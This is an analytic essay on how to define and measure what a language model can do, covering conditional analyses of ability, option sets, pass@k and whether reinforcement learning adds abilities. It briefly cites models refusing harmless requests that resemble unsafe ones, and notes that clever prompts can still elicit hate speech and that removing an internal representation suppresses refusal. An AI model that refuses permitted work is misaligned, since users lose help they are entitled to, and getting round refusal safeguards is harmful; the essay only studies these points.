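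Discarding the questions a model doesn't try to answer can greatly change its measured success rate. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, refuses 400 and answers 540 of the other 600 correctly. Its raw success rate is 0.54, but its rate on attempts is 0.90. The higher figure is a better guide to what the model can do if the refusals are unrelated to difficulty, as they sometimes are. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites earlier work in which models refused harmless requests that superficially resembled unsafe ones. But if the model refused the 400 hardest questions, 0.90 overstates its ability. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a whole domain when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

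Random output causes a further problem, which the three-digit case brings out. Take the bare prompt, with its success rate of 0.02, and suppose that the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 999 numbers. A tester rewords the question twice and keeps an answer only if the same number comes up all three times. The right number is about twenty times as likely as any particular wrong one, so it survives this filter far more often. The share of surviving answers that are correct is

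0.02³ / (0.02³ + 999 × 0.00098³) ≈ 0.89

A model that is right once in fifty tries therefore clears the threshold of one half, because its mistakes are inconsistent and the filter removes them as non-attempts. It is better to judge the whole distribution of outputs at once. Under the bare prompt, the most probable number is always the right one, whatever the question and however the tester words it. This is good evidence that the outputs are directed at answering, so all of them count as attempts and the success rate remains 0.02. The main definition allows this approach, since it requires only a best explanation.

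### Conditions where actions would be

Harding and Sharadin cite the act conditional analysis, but their definition has a different structure. It requires a set of conditions in which M would do X if M tried to, rather than an available action that would work. M tries to do X rather than some other action, as in the older conditional analysis. The options searched for one that works are prompts and decoding procedures.

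The tester chooses the decoding procedure, and the model does not try it. Any options here therefore belong to the tester, like the operator of the lift. This is not an objection to Harding and Sharadin, who set out to analyse ability claims about things that may not be agents. But background conditions would fail the performance test if we treated them as the model's own options.

On the main definition, the model in the three-digit case can answer. The step-by-step prompt is enough, with a success rate of 0.60, and so is the code tool, if it counts as a background condition. Even the bare prompt might be enough, because the tester may switch to greedy decoding, which would return the right number every time if it were more probable than any wrong number.

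### The model that never tries

Developers train chatbots on people's preferences between outputs, partly to stop them from producing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly leaves a model's underlying abilities alone and makes it try less often, which would explain why clever prompts can still elicit hate speech. They then imagine perfect training, after which the model would never try to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It seems to them that this training would remove the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case their definition implies that it still has the ability. They recognise this as the old counterexample to the conditional analysis, with the model in place of Larry and his phobia.

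The protocol would discard every output and leave nothing to count. The tester also can't say that the model passes because none of its attempts failed, since that is true of anything that never tries, including the guesser in the three-digit case, which picks its number without regard to the question. The conditional has to be about what would happen if the model did try, and Harding and Sharadin doubt whether the conditional has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little.

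Their intuition about the perfectly trained refuser is also open to dispute. Larry seems unable to take the candy, but most people would say that a woman of firm principle *could* write a hateful pamphlet, though she never would. The refuser might be like either of them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one way of thinking about capabilities that supports the comparison with the woman. On this view, a model is capable of addition if it contains any circuit that can add, even if that circuit is never active, so a refuser with an intact but idle circuit for hate speech keeps the ability. Some evidence suggests that refusal in real models is separable from the underlying ability. According to *When Tools Get in the Way*, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a simple internal representation suppresses refusal. But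 a model without that representation is not quite the same model whose ability was in question.

If the refuser really has lost the ability to produce hate speech, the analysis needs a way to exclude hate speech from its options. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing the act conditional analysis's requirement that the action be available. They leave this requirement out of their definition but say it can be added if needed.

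### Availability as probability

The amendment needs an account of which actions are practically available to a system that only produces text. In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin propose to measure an action's availability by how probable the action is. Let S(A) be the set of all strings that count as carrying out the action A. Given an input x and background conditions B, the availability of A is

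Σ Pr(y | x, B), summed over every string y in S(A)

Harding and Sharadin count an action as available to the extent that it is "something the LLM is likely to do". If no string would carry out the action, it is not available at all, so a model that only writes text can't have the option of raising an arm.

The proposal groups strings by what they do, which solves part of the problem about improbable texts. A model might have a million ways of declining an invitation, each with a probability of 0.0000005. Each wording is very unlikely, but together they give declining an availability of 0.5. Availability also comes in degrees, which seems right for a system that moves gradually from never doing something to doing it every time. The proposal also gives the verdict that Harding and Sharadin wanted about the refuser, because strings of hate speech have a total probability of practically zero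 whatever the prompt.

But the formula contains the input x, so an action's availability is defined only for a given prompt. If the prompt is "What is 23 + 34?", writing a sonnet is almost entirely unavailable to a good model, but that doesn't mean the model can't write sonnets. The amended analysis therefore still needs the main definition's search through background conditions.

It also needs a threshold, because requiring only a non-zero probability would be too weak. Harding and Sharadin describe a model that picks tokens uniformly at random and so might write anything. They do not say how probable an output must be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for a related purpose. Success counts as practically impossible below a value close to zero, and the model counts as reliably capable rather than lucky above a higher value. Tasks in between belong to neither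 class. The higher value may be any number above zero and up to one, so whoever applies the definition must still choose it.

In the three-digit case, the decision matters a lot. If the correct answer is 417, the relevant action is to end with the answer 417, and its availability is just the success rate of each set-up:

| Set-up | Availability of giving the right answer | Able at threshold 0.0005? | Able at 0.01? | Able at 0.1? |
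|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 0.001 | Yes | No | No |
| Bare prompt | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code tool | 0.98 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the lowest threshold, the guesser can answer every question, so the option set fails the triviality test. At the middle threshold, the bare-prompt model counts as having an ability although it gets only one answer in fifty right. The table also shows that the conditional no longer affects the result. Giving the answer 417 always succeeds when the answer is 417, so once that action is available, asking what would happen if the model tried it adds no information. The amended analysis reduces to the claim that the right answer is probable enough, which is close to the possibility analysis that Harding and Sharadin set out to improve.

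### What a model tends to do

Measuring availability by probability also seems to confuse what a model could do with what it is likely to do. Susie's odd sentence about the world was improbable but well within her power. Researchers who evaluate models increasingly separate the two. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that when systems with similar capabilities differed in propensities such as risk aversion, their performance on tasks differed in predictable ways.

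In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) make the distinction between capability and propensity more precise by treating both as *dispositions*, stable features of a system that show in how it would behave under various conditions, as fragility shows in how a glass would respond to a blow. A capability shows in how the probability of a behaviour changes with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum, and a propensity shows in how it changes with incentives, such as a prompt that presents a harmful act as justified. Two models could have the same availability, each giving the right answer with a probability of 0.02, one because the sums are too long for it and the other because it has a low propensity to answer. Shortening the sums would make a right answer more likely only from the first model.

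Harding and Sharadin are aware of this difference. They recommend reporting a model's propensity to try separately from its capability, and their main definition makes that possible. They also merge the two in the footnote partly on purpose, because they wanted the refuser's complete unwillingness to count as an inability. But the footnote's measure falls with every small increase in reluctance, long before anyone would say that the model had lost an ability.

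### Probability given a request

The most promising repair is to measure the probability of an action *given a suitable request for it*. A model that never writes sonnets when asked about sums may write one nearly every time someone asks for a sonnet. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives a small example of such a measurement. Its main study recorded what three models wrote in ordinary storytelling and problem-solving tasks. In separate trials, the models produced one particular kind of content 80–87% of the time when explicitly asked for it. There were only 30 of these trials per model, and the paper presents them as an exploratory check, not a general measure of capability.

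The repair also handles Lizzie and her hundred buttons. If she presses one at random, she has a 0.01 probability of pressing button seven, so on the unrepaired proposal that act is barely available to her. But she presses button seven when asked to, whereas when asked to win the prize she still wins only about once in a hundred tries. The repair gives the right verdict on both claims because the request specifies the act in question, much as Mandelkern and colleagues let the set of available actions depend on that act.

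For this to work, a suitable request must name the goal without giving away the means. "Write 417" can test whether the model can write 417, but not whether it can answer the question, because any model that follows instructions would pass. In the three-digit case, the suitable request is the question itself, perhaps with some advice on how to approach it. The bare prompt then gives 0.02 and the step-by-step prompt gives 0.60, as before. So the repair separates ability from mere frequency, but it doesn't settle which wording of the request should count, and with a threshold of one half, whether the model counts as able depends on the wording.

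The repair also assumes that the model does what people ask. In effect, it replaces "if the model tried" with "if the model were asked", and these conditions differ whenever a model is unwilling. A model that always refuses to produce hate speech gets a probability of zero for it, as Harding and Sharadin wanted, but so does a model that has never learned a hateful word. If we call a request suitable only when it would overcome any reluctance, we assume that only reluctance prevents the output, which is what we wanted to find out.

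Voudouris and colleagues suggest a more indirect approach for dangerous behaviour that no permissible prompt brings out. The tester measures how well the model does harmless tasks with the same structure as the dangerous one, then extrapolates, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. This could distinguish a model that refuses the dangerous task but writes fluent invective about a fictional species from one that can't write invective at all. The tester needs to know which harmless tasks make the same demands as the dangerous one, and they regard working this out as the main scientific difficulty.

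## Single tokens as options

The strings in Harding and Sharadin's formula consist of tokens, and a token is the smallest unit that could count as a language model's option. At each step, the network scores every token in its vocabulary and the decoding procedure picks one, which looks very much like choosing from a finite menu known in advance. If tokens were a model's options, listing its vocabulary would settle the dispute over what belongs in the option set.

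### Tokens as actions in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good outputs, and researchers who apply it to language models often treat each token as an action. They describe generation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the current state and the action taken fix the odds of what comes next. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, wrote the version for language models as

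M = (S, A, f, r, ρ₀)

Each state in S is all the text so far, including the prompt, and the action set A is the vocabulary. The function f appends the chosen token to the text, r gives the reward for an action in a state, and ρ₀ is the distribution of prompts from which generation starts. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, use the same set-up to analyse current training methods. For a prompt x and a response y, they define the state and action at step t as

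sₜ = (x, y₀, …, yₜ₋₁) and aₜ = yₜ

The policy π samples aₜ from the distribution π(· | sₜ). Only the last token receives a reward, because the reward measures the quality of the complete response.

The set-up gives a clear sense to the idea that one token leads to success. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The *action value* Q(s, a) is then the probability of a correct response if the model writes token a in state s and continues as usual. Averaging over the tokens gives the success rate from s:

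V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summed over every token a

With the step-by-step prompt in the three-digit case, V is 0.60 at the start, so at least one first token has an action value of 0.60 or more. That token would count as a successful option at the threshold of one half. This claim is sensible but weak, because success is due almost entirely to what the model writes after the first token.

The fact that researchers train models this way is poor evidence that a model chooses between tokens. *CPGD* (2025) describes two widely used formulations, one with tokens as actions and one with whole responses, and Han and Hu compare them on numerical grounds that have nothing to do with agency. When the responses come from a slightly different policy than the one in training, the trainer has to reweight them by a ratio of probabilities. For a whole response, this ratio is the product of the ratios for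 its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and a few such responses can outweigh the rest. Using a separate ratio for each token avoids this problem, but the trainer then improves only an approximation of the real objective.

Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any language model's scores are the best possible action values for some reward function, as long as the objective also includes a bonus for randomness. Any model can therefore be described as choosing its tokens well by some standard. This doesn't show that a model really chooses its tokens, because the same description fits a model that samples tokens uniformly at random, which nobody would say chooses anything. Harding and Sharadin call this model UNIFORM. Its scores are all the same, and they are optimal for a reward function on which no token is ever better than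 another.

### How every string becomes reachable

Under ordinary sampling, the probability of a token a in state s is

Pr(a | s) = exp(uₐ/β) / Σ exp(u_b/β), summed over every token b in the vocabulary

where uₐ is the network's score for the token and β is the temperature. The exponential function is never zero, so every token has a positive probability at every step. Multiplying these gives every string up to the length limit a positive probability too, so every such string is reachable.

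If a positive probability makes a string an option, then for every task that some string completes, the model has an option that completes it. The model can then prove any theorem with a short enough proof and write any program that fits within the limit. The same is true of UNIFORM, which writes any given string of ten tokens with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ if its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Harding and Sharadin think very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM, and they use UNIFORM to argue that ability requires reliability.

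With this option set, any two systems with the same vocabulary and length limit would have exactly the same abilities, so the set fails the triviality test in every way that matters for comparing models. It doesn't make every system able to do everything, because a system can't raise an arm by producing a string, or produce a proof longer than the length limit.

The error is the premise that a token is available whenever its probability is above zero. The rest of the option account is not at fault here. If a model did write 417 when the answer was 417, it would have given the right answer, so the conditional holds. The "at least one" rule also causes no problem when the set contains only options that the subject could adopt for the goal. Equating availability with positive probability removes that restriction and leaves only the requirement that success be compatible with the facts. This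 is the possibility analysis that Mandelkern and colleagues rejected, with possibility relabelled as availability.

One could instead reject the step from single tokens to whole strings, but this helps only with long tasks. Someone who can play each note of a sonata may be unable to play the sonata, and perhaps a model that can write each token of a proof can't write the proof. Without that step, the token view supports only claims about action values, and UNIFORM's action values for a long proof are practically zero whatever the first token. In the three-digit case, however, each answer is a single token, so UNIFORM would still count as able to answer every question.

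A better repair makes availability depend on the goal, as in Lizzie's case. "Write 417" is then an option for answering the question only if the model has the information to pick it. *I Believe I Can φ*, an earlier paper by Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, calls the set of actions "contextually supplied", which makes it very different from a printed list of a model's tokens.

### What decoding removes

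In practice, people rarely sample from the whole vocabulary, so the set of reachable tokens is usually much smaller. Xiao and Zhu describe the common methods. *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Greedy decoding keeps a single token. Changing the temperature, as long as it stays above zero, changes the probabilities of the remaining tokens but doesn't remove any.

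The effect on the three-digit case depends on how probability is distributed among the wrong answers, which the bare prompt's success rate of 0.02 does not determine. Suppose that on every question, seven wrong numbers are more probable than the right one, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03. The right number has a probability of 0.02, the other 992 numbers share the remaining 0.16 equally, and tokens that are not numbers have negligible probability.

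| Decoding | Numbers in the pool | Probability of the right number | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 1,000 | 0.020 | Yes |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 380 | 0.022 | Yes |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 0.024 | Yes |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 7 | 0 | No |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | No |

On the token view, the model can answer under the first three settings and can't under the others. Yet its parameters are the same throughout, and it gives the right answer at most about once in forty tries at any setting. Repeated sampling would eventually produce the right number at the first three settings, but something would still have to recognise it. If the wrong answers were spread evenly, greedy decoding would succeed every time, so a probability of 0.02 is compatible with both perfect success and complete failure under greedy decoding.

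A defender of tokens as options could say that a narrow pool removes only the specific ability, as a missing racquet does for the tennis player, and that the general ability is what the model has under normal decoding. Normal decoding would then have to exclude full sampling, or UNIFORM would again count as having the abilities. And if "normal" means a certain value of k, whether the model has the general ability depends on a setting that someone probably chose to make the text read better.

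### Whether a deterministic decoder leaves alternatives

Greedy decoding leaves only one token with a positive probability in each state. If that token is the model's only option, the model can do only what it actually does. It also cannot but do it, because "can" and "cannot but" are equivalent when there is only one option.

A version of this problem arises in the free will debate. Kearl and Wallace recall that A. J. Ayer and others adopted the conditional analysis because it would let people have the ability to do otherwise even in a deterministic world. There may be a definite fact about what someone would have done if she had chosen differently, even though, given the exact state of the world, she was never going to choose differently. The same reasoning applies to a greedy decoder. A model that answers 416 to one question under greedy decoding may well write 417 when asked for that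 number, so it can write 417. Positive probability in the actual state is therefore not necessary for availability, and UNIFORM shows that it isn't sufficient either.

Sampling is also less different from greedy decoding than it looks. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, use a formula that separates the network's scores from the randomness. The next token is the one with the largest value of

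u_v + U_v

where u_v is the score of token v and U_v is random noise drawn from a particular distribution. Suppose 416 has a score of 2.0 and 417 has a score of 1.0. If the noise is 0.3 for 416 and 1.6 for 417, the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, and the model writes 417. Once the noise is fixed, sampling is as deterministic as greedy decoding. Its extra alternatives come from the noise, which has no connection with the question. Adding noise lets a model write 417 more often in states where 417 is wrong as well as in states where it is right, so it hardly amounts to more control.

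Kearl and Wallace also discuss a more graded analysis from David Lewis's posthumous notes. On this analysis, S can do X when some basic action would be a way of doing X and there is no obstacle to that action. An obstacle is something that would still prevent the action if things were slightly different. Greedy decoding might pick a wrong number with a probability of 0.30 over a right one with 0.29, but a small change in wording could reverse their order, so nothing here is an obstacle. If the right number had a probability of 0.02 instead, small changes would probably not help, so the wrong number's lead would be an obstacle. This seems a reasonable way to describe near misses, but it doesn't help with UNIFORM, since nothing prevents UNIFORM from writing any number.

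### One token, different acts

Even with a good test of availability, tokens may be the wrong things to list as options, because the same token can be a different act in a different state. In an example from Pona and colleagues, a model playing a text adventure selects its moves by number. It meets a bear in the woods and writes "2", which means hiding. What would it have done if it had met a lion in the jungle instead, where "2" means facing the lion and "1" and "3" are both cautious moves?

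Earlier methods work at the level of tokens. They infer which noise could have led the model to write "2", then apply that noise to the scores in the new state. This always raises the probability of "2", even though "2" meant hiding from the bear in the original state and means facing the lion in the new one. The method therefore treats the model's hiding from the bear as evidence that it would have faced the lion. This may be a problem for an option account, which depends on claims about what would happen in other situations. If similarity between situations is measured by tokens, a reckless act can count as the closest match to a cautious one.

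Pona and colleagues add a variable Y for the meaning of an action in its state, such as whether the action is cautious. Their method infers the noise behind the observed value of Y, predicts its value in the new state, and finds actions there that fit the prediction. It needs only samples from the model, not its internals. Experts can define the categories for Y, or another language model can discover them.

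Two experiments compared the approaches on text generation. The first altered GPT-2-XL's internal representations so that biographies about men became biographies about women, and tested whether the person's profession stayed the same in a sample of 250. The second replaced a word in the opening of a Reddit comment and tested whether the emotion stayed the same. The table gives the share of cases in which the most probable category changed, so lower is better.

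| Text and model | Categories for Y | Abstract method | Token-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2-XL | Professions | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Biographies, GPT-2-XL | Found by a model | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Comments, GPT-2-XL | Emotions | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Comments, GPT-2-XL | Found by a model | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotions | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Found by a model | 0.41 | 0.67 |

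The abstract method has an advantage by design, since it conditions on the category that the test then checks. The models are also small and old. The figures for the token-level method are more informative, because they show that when only the tokens and the noise carry over, the meaning is lost in between a third and two thirds of cases. For the adventure games, which are closest to the bear and the lion, Pona and colleagues offer only illustrative scenes. Their experiments don't address whether GPT-2-XL in any sense *chose* a profession, but they do make it hard to maintain that "2" is one option with a fixed identity across states.

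Choosing categories raises the same problem as dividing up options. Pona and colleagues warn that too few categories hide important differences and too many make the results hard to interpret. Someone has to decide whether "hide behind a tree" and "hide in a cave" are one act or two, because the token vocabulary doesn't determine this.

### Tokens as bodily movements

Given all this, the best defence of tokens is that they might be the means by which a model acts, while its options are things like hiding from the bear. Similarly, someone makes tea through hundreds of small movements. She couldn't make tea without them, but nobody would list them when asked what she could do this afternoon.

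Work on training agents fits this picture fairly well. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a model's environment receives complete turns, such as a search query or a tool call, and that nothing outside the model responds between tokens. They also show that describing an interaction in turns or in tokens gives the whole interaction the same probability and the same expected reward, so we can say that the model acts turn by turn while accepting that it works token by token. In one training run of a search agent, they examined a *critic*, a network that estimates the expected reward at each point. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in its estimates within an interaction. This is only one run, and part of the variation must reflect what the searches returned, which the agent didn't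 choose, but the result suggests that most individual tokens make little difference to the outcome.

The comparison with movements fits less well for tokens that carry a whole decision. The "2" in the adventure game is rather like raising an arm to vote, a basic action that someone can perform for a reason, whereas the word "the" in the middle of a sentence is more like the twitch of one muscle. Treating every token as a basic action would also bring back the trivial result on Lewis's analysis, because writing 417 would be a way of answering and nothing would prevent UNIFORM from writing it.

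The defence also needs the model to have something like the tea-maker's intention. Her hand moves to the kettle because she means to make tea, and if the kettle were on another shelf, her hand would move there. Similarly, something in the model would have to select hiding and then produce "2" in one state and "3" in another. Evidence that models plan beyond the next token is relevant to whether this happens. If it does, the token is a means, as the defence says, and the option is whatever the model selected. Otherwise, "hiding" is only an observer's name for what the token does in the game.

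## Whole responses as options

A complete response is a more natural candidate for an act than a token, because most questions about what a model can do are about complete responses. For example, "right" and "wrong" apply to a finished proof, not to a token in the middle of it. A person or a program gives one score to the complete output that the model returns for an input.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied this picture to training on people's preferences, where the reward arrives only once a response is complete. PPO, the standard method at the time, treated each token as an action and each unfinished text as a state. They argued that it made more sense to treat the whole response as one action and the prompt as the initial state. In tests with Llama and Pythia models, no longer treating unfinished texts as states preserved performance and made training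 simpler and faster.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, state the principle as "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Their method uses the probability ratio described in the section on tokens, but this ratio can become very large for long responses. For a 1,000-token response, they take its thousandth root, which reduces the earlier example of about 21,000 to 1.01. They report that a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base trained more stably and efficiently this way than with a token-level method.

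Training practice is no better evidence for responses than it was for tokens. *HISPO* (2026) objects that the method treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit and ignores its segments, and Zheng and colleagues themselves offer a token-level variant for work that takes several turns. Ability claims provide a better argument for treating responses as options. When we say "the model can answer this question", we mean it can achieve a result that, for most questions, requires a finished response. The model also produces the response itself, so responses pass the performance test.

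### Grouping responses by what they accomplish

Many different responses can give the same answer, and any particular long response is unlikely. In the three-digit case, the step-by-step prompt's success rate of 0.60 comes from adding the probabilities of all the responses whose working ends in the right number, and any one of them might have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. An account of ability therefore has to group responses by what they accomplish, as Harding and Sharadin's formula does.

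Researchers use different rules to group responses as successful or unsuccessful. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) scores mathematics with a program that accepts symbolically equivalent answers, so "1/2" and "0.5" should count as the same. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) requires an exact match apart from differences in capitals, articles and final punctuation, so a correct paraphrase would count as a failure. A stricter rule counts fewer responses as successful, which lowers the measured success rate even though the model is the same.

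Options can also be defined more or less coarsely. If "answer 416" and "answer 417" are separate options, one of them is certain to succeed, and whether the model can answer depends entirely on whether that option is available. This was the problem with measuring availability by probability. The alternative is to treat responding to the question as a single option, whatever string the model produces. This option succeeds with probability p, the model's success rate on the question. p is 0.02 with the bare prompt, so the model can't answer, and 0.60 with the step-by-step prompt, so it can. The coarser option seems better because, under sampling, chance partly determines which of the finer options the model carries out.

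### Drawing many responses

Researchers often let a model answer the same question many times and count the question as solved if any response is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k responses are wrong. Suppose we now count "draw k responses to this prompt" as an option, and call it successful if the right answer appears among them:

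| Responses drawn (k) | Guesser | Bare prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 35 | 0.03 | 0.51 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.87 | above 0.99 |
| 693 | 0.50 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

With a threshold of one half, the bare-prompt model counts as able to answer from k = 35, and the guesser from k = 693. At k = 693 the option set fails the triviality test, because any program that prints random three-digit numbers also counts as able to answer.

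Testers don't know p, so they draw n responses, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct response. For example, if 2 of 10 responses are correct and k is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five responses, and 56 of them miss both correct ones. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 straight into the first formula gives only 0.67. That shortcut is too low on average, because the formula flattens out as p rises, so overestimates of p add less than equally large underestimates take away. The counting method is unbiased, which means that it gives the right value on average over many repetitions. Mark Chen and colleagues used it in 2021 to test models that write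 code, and it has since become standard.

Drawing many responses is like letting Lizzie press many of her hundred buttons. If she may press all of them and a wrong press does no harm, she knows a sure way to win the prize, so she is able to win it even on the subjective reading. But this is an ability to win within a hundred presses. The extra presses would not help her on the falling plane, where ninety-nine of the buttons ignite the fuel. A programmer who can run a hundred candidate programs against a set of tests is like Lizzie when wrong presses are harmless, while a patient who has to act on one diagnosis is like Lizzie on the plane. So an ability claim based on pass@k should mention k.

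The comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is. Lizzie can keep track of which buttons she has pressed, but each sampled response starts from the same prompt and may repeat an earlier mistake. If Lizzie pressed a hundred times at random, with repeats allowed, she would win only about 63% of the time. Also, a user or a program decides to draw a hundred responses, so this option fails the performance test unless we count that program as part of the system.

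### Who recognises the right response

Lizzie's machine hands over the prize when she presses the right button. But a hundred responses that include the right answer are much less useful if nothing picks it out, and pass@k leaves out this selection step. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish pass@k from two practical methods: majority voting, and best-of-N, in which a separate verifier chooses a response. They prefer pass@k because they want to know the limits of what a model might produce, and majority voting and verifiers can miss a correct response.

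Pass@k does not measure whether a system can find the right answer by voting, which means choosing the answer it gives most often. Suppose the bare-prompt model answers one question 1,000 times, and its wrong answers are spread evenly. The right number appears about 20 times, a typical wrong number about once, and the most common wrong number perhaps five or six times, so the vote almost always picks the right one. Suppose instead that seven wrong numbers are more probable than the right one, as in the example in the section on tokens. The vote then goes to the most probable wrong number, which has a probability of 0.30, and drawing more responses makes this more certain. Pass@k is the same in both cases because p is 0.02 in both, but the system has a way to find the right answer by itself only in the first. Voting never helps the guesser, whose thousand numbers are all equally likely.

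Self-checking can also work, but it has to be very accurate when right answers are rare. Suppose the model checks each of its answers, accepts right ones with probability 0.9, and keeps sampling until it accepts one. If it also accepts 5% of wrong answers, the accepted answer is right only 27% of the time, because the model produces 49 wrong answers for every right one. If it accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the accepted answer is right 65% of the time, which is above the threshold. With this more accurate check, the guesser would reach about 8%. These figures assume that errors in checking are independent of errors in answering, which is optimistic, since whatever leads a model to a wrong answer may also lead it to accept that answer.

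With a perfect outside checker, such as someone with the answer key, both the model and the guesser reach 100%. The guesser takes longer but is just as successful, because the checker has all the information about which number is right. This suggests that selection should count towards a system's ability when the system does the selecting, and that an outside checker should be treated as part of the circumstances. When a model makes several attempts and compares them within one long response, p already includes its skill at choosing between them.

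Rare correct responses can still be valuable when a good verifier is available. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts, reranking and search with a verifier can find these responses and so solve problems. It warns that further training can remove them even while it improves the average score.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

That warning is part of a dispute about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each of the model's answers and training makes rewarded responses more probable. This clearly raises pass@1, the success rate with one response. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. They have argued mostly by comparing the trained model's pass@k with that of the *base model*, the model before this training.

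An invented example shows how the comparison can reverse as k grows. A base model solves an easy problem with probability 0.5 and a hard one with probability 0.02. Training changes these to 0.9 and 0, which raises average pass@1 from 0.26 to 0.45. But the base model is ahead at k = 4, and at k = 100 its average is 0.93 while the trained model's is 0.50.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with trained versions of each on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The pattern also held for programming problems and mathematics problems with images. During one of the team's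 own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

They concluded that reinforcement learning adds no fundamentally new reasoning. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. They also tested how predictable the trained model's responses were for the base model, though on only two problems, and found that the responses were similar to those the base model tends to write. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised the curve at every k. They inferred that reinforcement learning redistributes probability among responses that the base model could already give, whereas learning from a stronger model can add new ones.

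The base models might have reached some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues concede that, with an astronomically large k, even uniform sampling over the vocabulary would find a correct solution. Short answers can be guessed with a much smaller k. The answers in AIME, an American school competition, are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would score about 0.64 at k = 1,024. To rule out luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. This check followed a similar one in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an earlier paper on repeated sampling by Brown and colleagues. Yue and colleagues also note that a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck, which makes their programming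 results harder to dismiss.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k counts some responses as successes when it should not. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, requires both the final answer and the reasoning to be correct. The formula is the same, except that c counts only responses that pass both checks. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. A smaller model judged the reasoning in each response several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024.

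Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding a model only for its answers could improve its reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, it earns more reward on average, and training makes it more common. They admit that this can fail when a faulty habit happens to produce right answers.

Their reply is in effect about how to group responses, and the accident test supports their grouping. A base model that reaches 417 through two cancelling errors is like the novice archer who hits the target by coincidence. On their account, training added a real tendency to reason correctly. But the evidence is limited. The stricter measure showed little difference on the easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model didn't improve on Minerva, perhaps because its training problems were unlike Minerva's physics questions. A language model also did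 most of the judging. And a gap at K = 1,024 shows that the base model reasons correctly less often, but it may still be able to do so.

In 2026, Yang asked whether the crossovers were real. Pass@k values at neighbouring k come from the same responses, so two curves can cross by chance, and separate error bars at each k can't rule this out. Yang required simultaneous evidence that the trained model was ahead at some small k and behind at some larger one. Of four trained models that Yue and colleagues had used as main evidence, three failed this test, and the fourth passed narrowly before a correction for testing many models. But Yang used a different pool of 1,000 problems, and such tests often miss small losses, so these results don't refute the larger gap on Minerva.

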